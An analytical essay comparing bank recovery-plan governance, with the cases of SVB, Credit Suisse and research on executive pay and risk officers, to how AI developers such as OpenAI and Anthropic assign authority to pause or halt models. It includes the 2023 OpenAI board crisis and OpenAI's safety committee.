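The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic oversee companies whose main business is AI, but the board of a larger parent company has many other things to discuss and may never hear about a particular model. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. A board committee can't examine them all, so it depends on executives to select the few that matter. Under the framework, executives could go ahead with a model despite a serious warning and have no duty to tell a director.

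A few of the banking groups in the EBA's sample referred a warning to the parent whenever a subsidiary's board chose not to act on it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have no comparable explicit rule for a division that refuses to stop a model. Adding one would create little extra work for the board, because it would receive only the disputed cases.

A parent company can also make a pause easier to afford. According to an AFP report in The Standard, Anthropic would pay SpaceX, xAI's parent, $1.25 billion a month to use the data centres built to train Grok, xAI's model. Halting Grok's training wouldn't interrupt that income, though the contract also gives SpaceX a financial interest in Anthropic not halting its own training for long. Microsoft could similarly pause one of its own models and keep selling products that run on other companies' models.

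A parent company can end most of a model line for commercial reasons, as Amazon did with its Nova models. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* promises procedures to keep its most advanced models from exposing abilities that could cause severe harm, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, published by the OECD, says it tests Nova models against set danger thresholds. But according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, the company stopped developing its high-end Premier and Omni models and its image and video generators to concentrate on one larger model. Existing customers kept their support, much as they would in an orderly wind-down at a bank.

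Closing these products would have been far more dangerous for a company that made only AI models. But Amazon's products had fallen behind, and closing them is easier than holding back a successful one. The decision also came from the people who control budgets. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports that Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president, has overseen model development alongside chip design and quantum computing since December 2025. Closing a model threatens an executive with that range of work less than a manager whose only job is to build it.

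The parent's wealth therefore helps only if it also protects the people making the decision. A division's leaders may depend on its results for their budget and standing, even when a six-month delay would barely affect the parent. If the decision never reaches the parent, those leaders will weigh how a delay would hurt the division.

### Banks and developers compared

In this table, "activates" means starting recovery at a bank, and halting or holding back a model at a developer. "Not stated" means the published framework, or EU law for the bank, assigns nobody to the role.

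| Firm | Who approves the plan | Who activates it | Who can block or reverse | Who may restart | Who outside must be told | Who is personally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large EU bank | The management body | Usually the chief executive, sometimes the board | The board; the supervisor can order some measures | Not stated | The supervisor, whether the bank acts or declines to | The person named in the plan as responsible for keeping it current |
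| OpenAI | The chief executive, advised by SAG | The chief executive or a delegate | The full board; the SSC may delay a release | Not stated | The public, if OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival | The chief executive or delegate, who accepts the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive and the RSO | Probably either of them before a release; the board or trust if the case rests on rivals' models | Presumably the chief executive and the RSO | The trust, about decisions on Risk Reports | The RSO, for carrying out the policy |
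| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes | An unnamed "governance function"; the Launch Review forum for releases | Not stated | Not stated | Governments, about a serious unmitigated danger (an aim, not a duty) | Not stated |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Either of them, or only the Chief AI Officer | Possibly the company-wide launch review | Not stated | The public, through a report on each major release | The Chief AI Officer and the director |
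| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Authorities, about incidents that the law requires it to report | Unnamed "risk owners" |

Regulators require a European bank to choose for itself who activates its recovery plan, and a supervisor can send back a plan that leaves this out. If xAI's framework were a recovery plan, it could well be sent back for that reason.

Developers write their own rules and can change them. At Meta, the two executives who decide on releases also confirm changes to the framework, so they could relax the rule for stopping a model before having to apply it. A European bank can also revise its plan, but it can't remove its duty to tell the supervisor when it decides not to act. American banks are now closer to the developers in this respect because the OCC withdrew its guidelines.

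The duty to report a refusal may be the most useful bank rule for developers to adopt. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they may not learn that it continued training after a warning. Anthropic comes closest to the bank rule because its two executives must share their decisions on Risk Reports with the trust, but the trust isn't a public authority and usually can't stop them.

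Developers can copy little from banks on restarting, because EU law has the same gap. The gap probably does less harm at a bank, where capital and cash figures give everyone a rough idea of whether the trouble has passed. Developers have no comparable measure of whether a model has become safe enough, so more depends on who decides.

xAI's framework sets a strict rule but names no decision-maker, while Meta's names the Chief AI Officer but sets no strict rule. Meta's arrangement still falls short of the British system for banks, because under its framework the Chief AI Officer answers only to Meta, whereas the manager who owns a British bank's recovery plan answers to a regulator.

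## Do bank leaders act when acting costs them?

Even if a bank specifies exactly who activates its recovery plan, that person may not act, because they may do better by waiting. If the bank then fails, much of the cost falls on people who had no say.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the leaders of a troubled bank can act now or wait. If they act, they sell a good business cheaply, and the shareholders are left with a bank that is certain to be worth €6 billion. If they wait, there is a 60% chance that the trouble passes and the bank is worth €12 billion, and a 40% chance that it fails. Failure would leave the shareholders with nothing and cost others, such as depositors, the deposit insurance fund and local borrowers, €30 billion.

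For the shareholders, waiting is worth 0.6 × 12, or €7.2 billion, which is more than the €6 billion from acting. But waiting also has an expected cost to others of 0.4 × 30, or €12 billion, so its value to everyone together is minus €4.8 billion. Waiting is still rational for the shareholders because they can't lose more than their shares, so they get all of the gain and bear only part of the loss.

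But managers run the bank, not shareholders. Suppose the manager who decides has €2 million in pay from past years and will get a €0.5 million bonus only by waiting and only if the bank then recovers, which has a 60% chance of happening. If the past pay is safe either way, acting leaves the manager with €2 million, while waiting is worth an average of €2.3 million (2 + 0.6 × 0.5). If a failure would wipe out the past pay too, waiting is worth only €1.5 million (0.6 × 2.5), so the manager does better by acting.

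The same figures show how good the odds of recovery must be before each of them prefers to wait:

| Whose interest | Waiting pays if the chance of recovery is above |
|---|---|
| A manager whose past pay is safe | 0% |
| The shareholders | 50% |
| A manager who loses past pay if the bank fails | 80% |
| Everyone together | About 86% |

Putting past pay at risk therefore brings the manager's interests much closer to the public's than to the shareholders'. But other incentives can easily undo this. Suppose the manager would also lose a job worth another €1 million by acting, but would keep it if the bank waited and recovered. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × €3.5 million, or €2.1 million, so the manager would wait.

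Optimism has a similar effect, because the threat of losing money in a failure matters little to a manager who doesn't expect one. A manager who thinks the chance of recovery is 85%, when it is really 60%, expects €2.1 million from waiting even with all past pay at risk.

The example leaves out two good reasons for delay. Waiting a few days may show whether withdrawals are slowing, and a public rescue measure may frighten depositors who would otherwise have stayed. Partly for these reasons, European law lets a board decline to act after the bank hits a recovery indicator. An outsider may therefore find it hard to tell whether a bank's leaders who wait are gambling with other people's money, misjudging the odds or making a sensible choice.

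### Silicon Valley Bank changes its assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed on 10 March 2023, took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. SVB's leaders had early warning of this danger. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's inquiry, the bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017.

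In April 2022, SVB responded to a breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. Cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, and more so the longer they stay, so the new assumption offset more of the expected loss on the bonds. The measured risk fell although the bank still held the same bonds and deposits. According to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*, SVB hired a consultant that month to produce a report that rated its deposits as safer than before.

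SVB also removed the hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, expecting rates to come back down, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. Rates kept rising. SVB classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", an accounting category that kept falls in their market value from reducing its reported capital. The unrealized loss on these bonds grew from about $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, when the bank reported total equity of $15.5 billion.

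By the end of 2022, a partial retreat was barely possible for Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a bank that sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds must generally revalue all of them at market prices. Selling even a few at that point would have exposed a loss nearly as large as the bank's equity, whereas a year earlier the loss would have been painful but bearable. Waiting had made a sale far more expensive, which gave the bank's leaders another reason to put it off.

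SVB handled its cash problems in much the same way. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Management slowly began to arrange more sources of funding, and it switched to milder test assumptions. It didn't properly highlight the problem in its updates to the board until November. The bank never tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's standing loan facility, and in its last days it lacked the collateral and the arrangements to raise cash quickly.

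### Eight months without a chief risk officer

The CRO was best placed to object to all this, but SVB didn't have one for most of 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that the CRO stepped down on 29 April and a successor started on 27 December. A former risk officer of Citigroup's consumer lending business described a similar gap, saying his post had been open for eight months before he took it in 2007. But SVB's gap covered the months when rates rose fastest and the bank began to fail its cash tests.

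On paper, SVB's CRO had strong protection, because the bank's *Risk Committee Charter* (2022) made a committee of the board responsible for appointing, evaluating, paying and dismissing the CRO. But in May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022), writing jointly with California's bank supervisor, told the board that this committee had never met the CRO without other executives present and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. The inspector general found that management removed the CRO over doubts about experience and qualifications. The committee may have formally consented, and the doubts may have been justified. Even so, a CRO whose reputation with the board depends on the chief executive isn't well placed to contradict the chief executive.

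A CRO in office might also have had nowhere to take an objection. According to the letter to the board, the management risk committees only gave advice and had no clear path for escalating every kind of risk. When the bank breached one of its main risk limits, the business unit that owned the risk wrote the plan for fixing the breach, and the bank's rules didn't specify who had to review and approve it. The recovery plans that never identified who takes the decision had the same gap, but here it affected everyday limits, which matter long before anyone considers recovery.

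The breaches of the interest rate limits began five years before the vacancy, so the vacancy can't explain everything. But it probably left the bank without one of the last people who had a duty to complain.

### What SVB paid its executives for

Through 2022, SVB based its senior managers' pay on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and did not include any measure of risk. Removing the hedges and keeping the bonds both supported short-term profit. The Federal Reserve concluded that managers had a financial incentive to put profit ahead of sound risk management. On the day the bank failed, it paid its senior executives millions in bonuses for 2022, according to Bank Director's *What Silicon Valley Bank's Failure Means for Incentive Compensation*.

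However, no inquiry has shown that an executive kept the bonds in order to earn a bonus. The inspector general's account leans towards misjudgement by the bank's leaders, who failed to understand how exposed the bank was and trusted too much in their customers' loyalty. Professional investors made a similar mistake. On 1 March 2023, twelve share analysts recommended buying SVB's shares, eleven recommended holding them and one recommended selling. The Federal Reserve also warned in the *Preface* (2023) to its findings that it was writing quickly and with hindsight.

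Still, misjudgement doesn't fully explain the changed assumptions. Someone at SVB saw that the bank was over its limit, and the bank responded by changing how it measured the risk. It did this for interest rates and again for cash, and both times the new measurement let it avoid a costly change. Leaders can do this sincerely, because a bank always has to guess how long deposits will stay, and leaders can easily believe the convenient guess when their bonuses depend on it.

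SVB finally acted on 8 March 2023, when it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers read this as a sign of distress and withdrew about $42 billion the next day. The bank expected requests to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and the authorities closed it that morning. So the fear that acting will cause a panic is reasonable, and bank leaders will remember this case when they next have to decide. But customers panicked partly because the loss had grown so large, and the same announcement in early 2022 would have revealed a much smaller one.

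### Credit Suisse protects its core business

Credit Suisse had more time and more warnings than SVB. It lost CHF 1.7 billion in 2021, partly through its dealings with Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed that March. It then lost money in every quarter of 2022. The main account of what its leaders did is *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor.

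In April 2022, FINMA told Credit Suisse's board that the group's main bank had thin capital and asked for emergency options. Credit Suisse replied with several requests for relief from the rules and plans to sell some businesses in the short or medium term. FINMA saw no substantial step by the bank to improve its position through its own efforts. Relief from the rules would have made the figures look better without making the bank safer, much like SVB's changed assumptions, although Credit Suisse needed permission and SVB did not.

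Confidence broke in October 2022, after a rumour on social media. Customers withdrew CHF 138 billion in the last quarter of the year, from deposits of about CHF 370 billion. The bank's leaders then had a range of measures available, many of them from the recovery plan:

| Measure | What the leaders did | Their reason, or the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Raise new capital | Raised CHF 4 billion in late 2022 | It paid for their new strategy |
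| Sell the securitised products business, part of the investment bank | Announced a partial sale in October 2022 | It fitted the new strategy |
| Sell parts of wealth management | Refused | It would have affected the core strategy |
| List part of the Swiss bank on the stock exchange | Refused | It would have affected the core strategy |
| Shrink the balance sheet and stop taking new business | Did very little | Bad publicity and lower future earnings |
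| Borrow emergency cash from the central bank | Refused in October 2022, accepted in March 2023 | The stigma of needing it |
| Sell the whole group | Prepared slowly, under repeated pressure | They didn't appear to treat it as a priority |

The leaders were clearly willing to take some painful steps. The capital increase diluted the existing shareholders, and the bank also cut jobs and other costs. But they refused any step that would have meant giving up the business they were trying to save. According to FINMA, the strategy they announced in October 2022 was "too little, too late".

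Credit Suisse's leaders had some grounds for their choices. Selling a bank's most profitable parts can leave behind a bank that nobody wants, a risk the OCC's old handbook also mentioned. Credit Suisse had enough cash to meet the withdrawals in October 2022 without the central bank, and its position steadied in January and February. The leaders' fear of the stigma of central bank borrowing was also reasonable. The bank announced on the night of 15 March 2023 that it would borrow from the central bank, and withdrawals rose from CHF 13.2 billion that day to CHF 17.1 billion the next. Customers had also heard other bad news by then, so the announcement may not have caused the increase.

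The refusals would be easier to defend if the leaders had used the quiet months to prepare for a second run. They prepared for an emergency sale of the group only after several interventions by FINMA, and named possible alternative buyers only on Saturday 18 March, the day before the government announced the takeover by UBS. Preparing a sale in private would have cost little and committed them to nothing, but it would have meant planning for the end of their own jobs.

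The recovery plan was also too optimistic. When Credit Suisse tried to use it, the bank couldn't get close to the prices the plan assumed for a sale under stress, and it couldn't find buyers for some businesses in time. Leaders who believe they can sell a division at a fair price whenever they need to will see little harm in waiting another quarter.

### New leaders and old bonuses

Replacing a bank's leaders may not make it act sooner, even though new leaders can blame the losses on their predecessors. Credit Suisse changed its chair twice and its chief executive twice between 2020 and 2022, and by the last quarter of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of its executive board were new. An interim chief risk officer served for most of 2021, and at one point the same director chaired both the audit committee and the risk committee. The new leaders had no old mistakes to hide, but they had staked their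 reputations on a new strategy, and selling the core of the bank would have meant abandoning that strategy within months. The turnover also left the bank with fewer people who knew how it worked.

Credit Suisse's bonuses gave its leaders little reason to fear a bad result. Over its last ten financial years, the bank lost a cumulative CHF 2.1 billion and paid more than CHF 33 billion in variable pay. When it set bonuses, it excluded what it called extraordinary events, so the large fines and losses hardly counted. In 2022 it lost CHF 7.3 billion, yet it planned CHF 1.75 billion in variable pay for that year and reduced this to CHF 1 billion under pressure from FINMA. Shareholders approved the pay report every year, though the last one received only 50.6% of the vote.

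The board also created a plan that would pay out CHF 0.5 billion if the bank met certain strategic targets. This closely resembles the bonus in the invented example, which the manager gets only by waiting and recovering. The board had a fair reason for the plan, since key staff leave a failing bank quickly. But people who will earn a bonus if a strategy succeeds are poorly placed to judge whether to abandon that strategy.

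FINMA has an interest in blaming the bank, because its report also defends its own supervision. However, its account of the refusals is detailed, and Wenger (2025) reports in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry into the authorities also criticised years of mismanagement at the bank.

### Did executives have enough to lose?

Two failures can't show how common this behaviour is. Inquiries also cover only banks that fail, so they miss those whose leaders delayed and got lucky. Economists have therefore compared larger groups of banks, mostly around the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

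In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz measured the 2006 bonuses, shares and options of chief executives at 95 US banks and followed the banks' performance through the crisis. Banks that gave their chief executives large cash bonuses or many options did not do worse, as they should have if badly designed pay had caused the trouble. The study found some evidence that banks did worse where the chief executive's interests were closest to those of the shareholders, and none that they did better.

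The median chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. These executives generally didn't sell before the crash and lost a great deal of money. The researchers took this as a sign that the executives hadn't seen the crash coming and had believed they were serving their shareholders. This fits the arithmetic above quite well, since a manager who thinks like a shareholder waits whenever the chance of recovery is above 50%, and an optimistic manager waits even more readily.

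Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann reached a harsher conclusion in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). They used public filings to add up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had received from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. The total was about $1.4 billion for the Bear Stearns team and about $1 billion for the Lehman team, in both cases well above the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of the period. The executives lost heavily in the collapse but still came out ahead over the whole period.

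The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because one measures executives' losses in the crisis and the other measures their gains and losses over a longer period. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth $10 million, collects $30 million in bonuses and share sales over eight years, and loses another $40 million in shares when the firm fails. The executive has lost $40 million in the crisis but is still $20 million ahead over the whole period. At the time of the decision, this executive had a lot to lose but would keep the $30 million even if the firm failed.

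Bebchuk and his colleagues argued that one can't dismiss pay as a cause by saying the executives lost everything, because the executives didn't. The researchers didn't prove that pay was the cause, and they covered only two firms. The executives also still held shares at the end, which counts against the idea that they knew what was coming.

Later work suggests that the timing of pay matters more than the mix of bonuses and shares. In *Managerial Myopia and the Mortgage Meltdown* (2018), Adam Kolasinski and Nan Yang measured how soon chief executives' contracts let them sell their shares and exercise their options. Firms whose chief executives could cash in sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into financial distress. Fahlenbrach and Stulz had looked at how much executives held, which doesn't show how soon they could sell.

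But even if pay and risk are firmly linked, the risk may cause the high pay. Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman pointed out in *Yesterday's Heroes*, published in 2015, that a risky firm may have to pay more to attract cautious managers, because much of their pay is in shares that could collapse. They found that firms whose share prices had been riskier many years earlier tended to pay more, and the later pay couldn't have caused that earlier risk.

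### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

If the people who earn the profits are tempted to wait, a bank can give more power to someone who doesn't earn them. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer (CRO), whether the CRO was one of its top executives, how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

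Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their shares' worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The pay comparison is a useful measure because a CRO who earns a tenth of what the chief executive earns probably has little influence, which an organisation chart wouldn't show.

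In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid examined 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Share returns and return on equity were significantly better at banks where the CRO reported directly to the board than at banks where the CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, didn't go with better results and sometimes went with worse ones. Both papers support the complaint about SVB, where the board got its assessment of the CRO from the chief executive.

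The evidence that risk officers restrain banks is mixed. For *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a bank's holdings of new and complex derivatives tended to rise after it appointed a chief risk officer (CRO). They suggested that many CROs saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else had the job of policing them.

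In all three papers, the banks chose their own risk officers, which weakens the evidence. Cautious directors who remember an earlier crisis might avoid risky mortgages and also hire a respected CRO who reports to them. Directors at a neighbouring bank might want fast growth and a CRO who won't get in the way. If the first bank then did better in a crash, a researcher would find that banks with strong CROs were safer, even though the directors' caution had produced both the strong CRO and the safety. The two banks' losses might have been much the same if they had swapped CROs.

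Ellul and Yerramilli knew about this problem and also compared each bank with itself over time. This accounts for lasting differences in culture between banks, but not for a change within one bank. If a bank gets a more cautious board, which promotes the CRO and sells the riskiest loans in the same year, the CRO will appear to have reduced the bank's risk.

A better test uses banks that were required to have a chief risk officer (CRO). The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required a board risk committee at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and a CRO as well at those with more than $50 billion. In *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2024), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make the change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They found no evidence that either a risk committee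 or a CRO reduced risk. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, a 2021 working paper, Stulz and three other economists also found that setting up a risk committee didn't lower a bank's risk on average. They argued that the committee may still be doing its job, which may be to ensure that the bank takes the risks its board has chosen, even if those are large.

These results should lower confidence in the earlier ones, but they don't quite contradict them. A law can force a bank to create a post but can't easily force its chief executive to listen to the person who holds it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure the CRO's standing, while the studies of Dodd-Frank mostly measured whether the committee and the post existed. Standing may matter while the post alone doesn't, or standing may just be another sign of a cautious board.

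These researchers measured share prices, bad loans and derivatives. They had no record of a CRO asking for a business to be stopped, or of whether the bank agreed. A study that recorded only whether a bank had a risk committee and a CRO would have counted SVB as having both at the start of 2022.

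## Can an AI developer's board overrule its chief executive?

Bank leaders often put off a costly rescue because they would lose money or their jobs by starting one. OpenAI's outside directors had less to lose in November 2023, because they held no equity in the company. They helped dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night, Altman was set to return and two of the three were set to leave.

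OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the business. Microsoft had put in about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, but neither it nor any other investor had a vote on the decision. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of the directors could also remove any other director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting.

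Until that year, though, Altman's critics on the board lacked the votes. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five. Three directors then left, leaving six, and four votes became enough. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Much of what outsiders know about the preparations comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, in which several of the people involved testified under oath. Musk alleged that OpenAI's leaders had shifted into "a moneymaking mode behind his back", as Fortune (2026) put it. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle who was right about Altman.

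### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the later trial, he testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

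The outside directors asked Sutskever to put the evidence in writing, and he produced a 52-page memo. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with several of the other people they concerned, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

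On Friday 17 November the board told Altman of his dismissal minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned within hours. Three senior researchers then resigned too.

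OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, which would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

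On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, instead of bringing Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues", according to Fortune (2023).

The staff letter began circulating on Monday. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. The final count was 745, or about 97%, though the Associated Press couldn't confirm that every signature was genuine. The signatories demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which they said had promised every employee a job.

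One of them, the research scientist Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever signed too. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, attributes Sutskever's change of heart to fear that the company would fall apart.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. At that price, an employee with 0.001% of the company had shares worth about $860,000 on paper. The sale could have closed the next month.

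Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and joined two new directors, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation.

Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon back on track. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers, and that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us". The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer.

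### Was safety the cause?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. They also found that the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was developing them, or its finances.

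WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, and had given its real reasons in its public statement. But the firm also found that Altman's conduct hadn't made dismissal necessary, and that the directors had moved fast, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

OpenAI published only a summary, written by a committee of the directors who had replaced the old board. That committee recommended keeping Altman, so it had some interest in a finding that safety wasn't the issue. But Sutskever's testimony broadly agrees with the finding. He described his complaints as being about Altman lying and setting executives against one another. Murati's testimony also agrees. She said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology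 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Still, candour and safety are hard to separate when a board depends on the chief executive for its information. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Sutskever's memo described a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before an internal board that reviewed releases. He later admitted he had known about this only second-hand and didn't know whether the review had taken place. Even if no particular model worries them yet, directors need information they can trust about safety tests to decide sensibly whether to halt one.

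### Two readings of the reversal

Many people concluded from this that a board's formal power is worth little if the staff, the investors and the main partner can all leave together. The facts fit this conclusion quite well, since the dismissal was overturned without anyone going to court. The directors could keep control of the nonprofit, but they couldn't make 745 people work for it. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave much more believable, because they could follow Altman without having to look for work.

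On the opposite reading, the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly. It removed a popular leader over a question of character and didn't order a pause. PBS reported that it refused to give specific reasons even as the company was collapsing. Nadella, whose company had billions at stake, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever agreed that the process had been rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

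A better explanation would probably have won the board some support, but probably not enough. Murati hardly needed one, since she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she still tried to bring him back. A person could believe the complaint about Altman and still think that firing him was worse. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would also have existed regardless of how well the directors explained themselves.

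A pause would have been easier to defend than the dismissal. If the board had instead delayed one model for two months after a failed test and shown the staff the results, the employees would have kept their leader, their jobs and probably their share sale, and some of the safety researchers would have taken the board's side. It is very unlikely that 97% of the company would have threatened to leave, as they did over the dismissal.

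But if Altman had refused to carry out the delay, the directors would have had to give way or dismiss him, which would have put them back in the position of November 2023, though with a better explanation. A board's power to order a pause therefore depends partly on whether it could survive dismissing a chief executive who ignores the order. The 2023 crisis is strong evidence that OpenAI's board couldn't survive a sudden and unexplained dismissal, but much weaker evidence about a pause that the chief executive would accept despite disliking it.

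### A safety committee without the chief executive

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and made it an independent committee of the board that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Adam D'Angelo, the only outside director who had sat on both the old board and the new one;
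- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general;
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Altman was not on the committee. Executives were to brief it on the safety tests for major models, and it had already reviewed the tests for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

OpenAI also planned for the committee to approve a new safety framework with launch criteria. The Preparedness Framework it published seven months later makes the chief executive responsible for changes, so either the plan changed or it was about a different document.

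OpenAI repeated in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, in February 2025, that the committee could delay a release. It has not announced that the committee has ever done so. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its own researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision only to the company.

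The committee's power may have an effect even if it is never used, because executives who expect the committee to stop a model may hold it back themselves. That would be the best outcome for the committee, but outsiders would see only the executives' decision and could not tell this committee from one that never objects.

### What the attorneys general required

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have opposed the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments to Delaware, and the California Attorney General's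 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains those to California.

| Commitment | How it could help to stop a model | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | It can replace directors who ignore a danger | At first, almost the same people sat on both boards |
| The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee doesn't have to show that the model broke a rule | The text mentions halting a release, but not a training run |
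| The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all the company's board meetings and gets the same information | The chair can learn of a problem without waiting for a briefing | The chair has no vote on the company's board |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | They can't cite lost profit as a reason to go ahead | The mission is broad enough to support either side |
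| OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it materially changes the SSC's authority | It can't weaken the committee quietly | California's memorandum requires notice of such a change, not consent |

California also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Those actions concern model development as well as deployment, so the committee could perhaps use this right to delay a training run. But the phrase is general, and a chief executive who disagreed could argue that the attorneys general meant it to cover only releases.

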